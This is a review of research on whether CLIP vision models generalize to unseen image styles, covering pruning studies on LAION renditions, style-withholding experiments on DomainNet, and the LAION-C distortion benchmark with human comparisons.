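| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Renditions, original sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 | 22.0 |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
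| 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6 | 42.1 | 41.5 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 | 40.7 |

Swapping 13 million renditions into the training set more than doubled accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The model trained on the random sample was almost as accurate on renditions after seeing far fewer of them, an estimated 4.5 to 8 million, although the sample also contained many ambiguous pictures.

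The pattern held for training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. On most cleaned rendition sets, models trained on natural images scored about 40 percent as high as models trained on equally large random samples of LAION-200M. They did about as well or better on photographs. Their effective robustness matched that of other LAION models on shifted photographs but was much lower on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it was closer to that of models trained on ImageNet.

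These results fit the second explanation best. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new styles. "Illusion" is a strong word, because the model still gets 17.8 percent of renditions right, while guessing among hundreds of classes would get less than 1 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that CLIP generalizes slightly.

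Even the 17.8 percent may overstate how well CLIP generalizes to unseen styles. If 2 percent of LAION-Natural is misclassified, as the validation result suggests, the set contains over a million pictures that aren't natural images, and some of them are probably drawings.

Other features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect of removing renditions. Strict filtering also removed ambiguous pictures, which combine photographic and drawn elements and may be especially useful for connecting the two. The swapped mixtures lack most of them too, so this can't explain the 23-point gain from swapping. The researchers also didn't match the objects shown in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. If web artists favour the objects that appear in rendition test sets, the added renditions would teach the model about those objects as well as the style. But the photographic test sets cover many of the same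 classes, and accuracy on them didn't rise.

### Photographs among the test renditions

The researchers also hand-labelled 1,000 pictures from each of 12 test sets. The table gives the results for eight of these sets, in percent.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 93.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.2 | 85.9 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
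| DomainNet photographs | 83.6 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| DomainNet paintings | 10.1 | 79.5 | 10.4 |
| DomainNet clip art | 4.8 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| DomainNet infographics | 13.4 | 72.0 | 14.6 |
| DomainNet Quickdraw | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues list ImageNet-R among the test sets in which at least 5 percent of the pictures are of the wrong type. They base this on their classifiers, which labelled 9.8 percent of ImageNet-R as natural at their ordinary settings. In the hand labels, only 2.2 percent of the pictures are natural, so ImageNet-R is probably cleaner than the paper suggests. Ambiguous pictures are more common than natural ones and may include many of the tattoos and sculptures that Hendrycks and colleagues collected.

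Cleaning cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. It lowered the average score of the model trained on natural images by 4 points across the seven rendition sets, but hardly changed the scores of the models trained on mixtures. The original sets therefore make a model trained on natural images look somewhat better at renditions than it is.

Strict cleaning also removes borderline cases like detailed paintings, which such a model probably classifies most accurately. The 17.8 percent is therefore best read as its accuracy on clear-cut renditions. On the original sets, swapping in 13 million renditions still raised accuracy by 18.5 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the cleaning.

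The few renditions in ImageNet appear to make no difference to accuracy. ResNet-50s trained on about a million of ImageNet's natural images did about as well on every test set as ResNet-50s trained on random ImageNet samples of the same size. This supports researchers' interpretation of the accuracy lines for standard models as the performance of networks that have seen almost only photographs.

### How many renditions CLIP needs

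Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportion of renditions in a training set of fixed size to find the mixture with the best combined accuracy on photographs and renditions. The main text gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so only an equal mixture is consistent with both.

Another experiment added renditions to a fixed number of natural images. Models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP therefore seems to learn features from photographs that are useful for drawings, and it may need only a modest number of drawings to apply them. Adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

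### Learning one style from others

CLIP's web data contain many styles, so a model trained only on photographs is an extreme case by comparison. A style new to CLIP would probably resemble some in its training data, so training on cartoons and paintings might help it classify pencil sketches.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP generalizes to new styles by controlling which styles and classes it was trained on. They started with ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet's photographs, then added DomainNet's other styles in different combinations. They kept the training sets about the same size, so adding one kind of picture meant using fewer of the others.

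All the models were evaluated on the same test images, which showed 15 classes (including banana, barn, lion, saxophone and tractor) in a single style. Each model had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Training pictures | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
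| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, plus the test style for 330 other classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, four other styles, and the test style for 330 other classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, plus the test style for the 15 tested classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5 to 30.1 percent, although the training data included none of DomainNet's sketches. The last row gives an estimate of the accuracy CLIP could reach if trained on the tested classes in the test style. Training on other styles closed over two fifths of the gap to that estimate for sketches, and about as much for clip art. It didn't help with paintings, possibly because many paintings already look enough like photographs.

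The choice of styles mattered as well as their number. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and Quickdraw added little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches helped most with clip art.

Kempf and colleagues found the same trend with two vision transformers and with another contrastive loss, although the gains were often smaller. One transformer's accuracy on sketches rose only from 5.9 to 8.2 percent. Training on more styles also improved ordinary classifiers that learn from labels, but CLIP was more accurate throughout.

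### When partial exposure doesn't help

Training on sketches of 330 other classes ought to help CLIP recognize a sketch of a banana, because it should learn what sketches look like from those classes and what bananas look like from photographs. Kempf and colleagues call this compositional generalization, because the model has seen the class and the style separately but not together.

In these experiments, training on some classes of a style brought no clear benefit on that style and sometimes did harm. When the training data already included the other styles, adding the 330 classes of sketches changed accuracy on the tested sketches from 30.1 to 28.1 percent. When the training data otherwise contained only photographs, adding 330 classes of clip art lowered accuracy on clip art from 20.3 to 17.1 percent. Some of these differences are close to the variation between training runs, so the lack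 of a benefit is better established than the harm.

The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in its training data belonged to one of 330 classes, so it may have learned that sketches always show one of those classes. It would then tend to label a sketch of a banana, which was not among them, as one of the 330.

They tested this by replacing the DomainNet sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, using only objects that weren't among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the tested sketches rose from 28.1 to 36.9 percent when training included the other styles, and from 19.2 to 27.1 percent when it didn't. Training on sketches therefore helps with new classes as long as it doesn't also push the model towards particular wrong answers. At 36.9 percent, the model had closed about 70 percent of the gap between training on photographs and training on the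 tested sketches themselves.

This may explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy in the pruning study. LAION still had millions of drawings, so CLIP could combine what it had learned about drawings with what it had learned from photographs. Kempf and colleagues suggest this interpretation but say further work must rule out other factors. For example, many drawings of the tested classes may have survived the pruning because they were less similar to the test images than the closest ImageNet picture was.

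### The failure on doodles

CLIP fails most clearly on the doodles in Quickdraw. After training on the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes, it recognized 50.7 percent of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7 percent of doodles from the 15 remaining classes. It couldn't apply what it had learned about doodles to classes such as lion and saxophone, which it knew from photographs, paintings and sketches.

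The captions might have been the cause. About half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which could lead CLIP to encode doodles separately from other pictures. Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with neutral captions such as "an image of a lion". The final encodings of doodles moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7 percent.

Kempf and colleagues then compared how the network processed the same class in different styles. For each class and style, they identified the neurons that most affected the answer and the connections between them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and the similarity score for the groups of connected neurons was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles. They conclude that CLIP generalizes only when it processes different styles in sufficiently similar ways. The result is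 consistent with that, but the difference in scores is modest and could result from how unusual doodles look rather than being the reason for the failure.

### Illusion or weak generalization

The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every kind of rendition they could identify, and CLIP did poorly on renditions as a whole. Kempf and colleagues withheld one style at a time, and CLIP recovered part of the lost accuracy by learning from the others. CLIP generalizes poorly to renditions when it trains only on photographs, but training on a mixture of styles prepares it moderately well for some new styles, though very poorly for doodles.

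The experiments also differ in scale. Kempf and colleagues used base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million pictures. The largest was CC12M, a set of captioned web pictures. Adding other styles to it raised accuracy on sketches only from 48.3 to 51.2 percent. But CC12M already contains many sketches and clip art pictures, so the test style was not new to CLIP and there was less to gain.

Neither group removed just one style from hundreds of millions of pictures and retrained CLIP on the rest. Kempf and colleagues propose extending the natural-image classifier to recognize individual styles, which would make this possible, but they lacked the computing power. Results were stable between 4 and 57 million pictures, which is some reason to expect the effect of removing all renditions to persist at a larger scale. They are weaker evidence of how a large CLIP model that has seen every style but one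 would handle the missing style.

Both Mayilvahanan studies and the work by Kempf and colleagues measure only models, but people are the usual standard for this ability. Most adults grew up with picture books, cartoons and road signs, so their success with sketches doesn't prove that they could recognize objects drawn in an entirely new style. People probably need fewer examples than models. Someone who saw 100 new drawings a day for 20 years would have seen 730,000, while the random sample of 57 million LAION pictures contained at least 4.5 million renditions. A fairer comparison would use pictures that are unfamiliar to both people and models.

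### Distortions designed to be unfamiliar

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to make such pictures. They took ImageNet validation photographs from 16 broad classes and distorted them in six ways, at five strengths each:

- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small unrelated pictures of matching colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and displaces the colour channels.
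- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers parts of it with patches of other images.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

These are edited photographs, so the set doesn't test whether a model can recognize an object that an artist has redrawn. But several of the distortions suppress or contradict the cues that renditions alter. Mosaic, for example, keeps the large-scale layout and colours but fills the picture with misleading local detail.

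To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ in the average and spread of their features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older test set with blur, noise and similar damage. LAION-C is therefore further from ordinary web pictures, but LAION may still contain similar images, since photographic mosaics and glitch art both exist on the web.

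The researchers also checked whether the distorted pictures contained enough information to classify them. They took a large CLIP model, trained on two billion LAION pairs and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it further on photographs with the same distortions. The table gives its accuracy averaged over all five distortion strengths.

| Distortion | Before (%) | After training on the distortions (%) |
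|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The model averaged 57 percent before this extra training, compared with 6 percent expected from guessing, so it could handle unfamiliar distortions to some extent. It averaged 88 percent afterwards. As with renditions, familiarity with the kind of picture made a large difference, even though the model's accuracy on undistorted photographs was already above 99 percent.

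Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of the 16 classes. The best of 58 models did about as well as the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people were ahead on the strongest Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. In earlier tests, by contrast, people easily beat networks on distorted pictures. Many of the 58 models still did worse than people on Mosaic and Glitched.

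Models and people also made different mistakes. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels, among other cues. If so, they may recognize a boat hidden under stickers partly from the water still visible around it.
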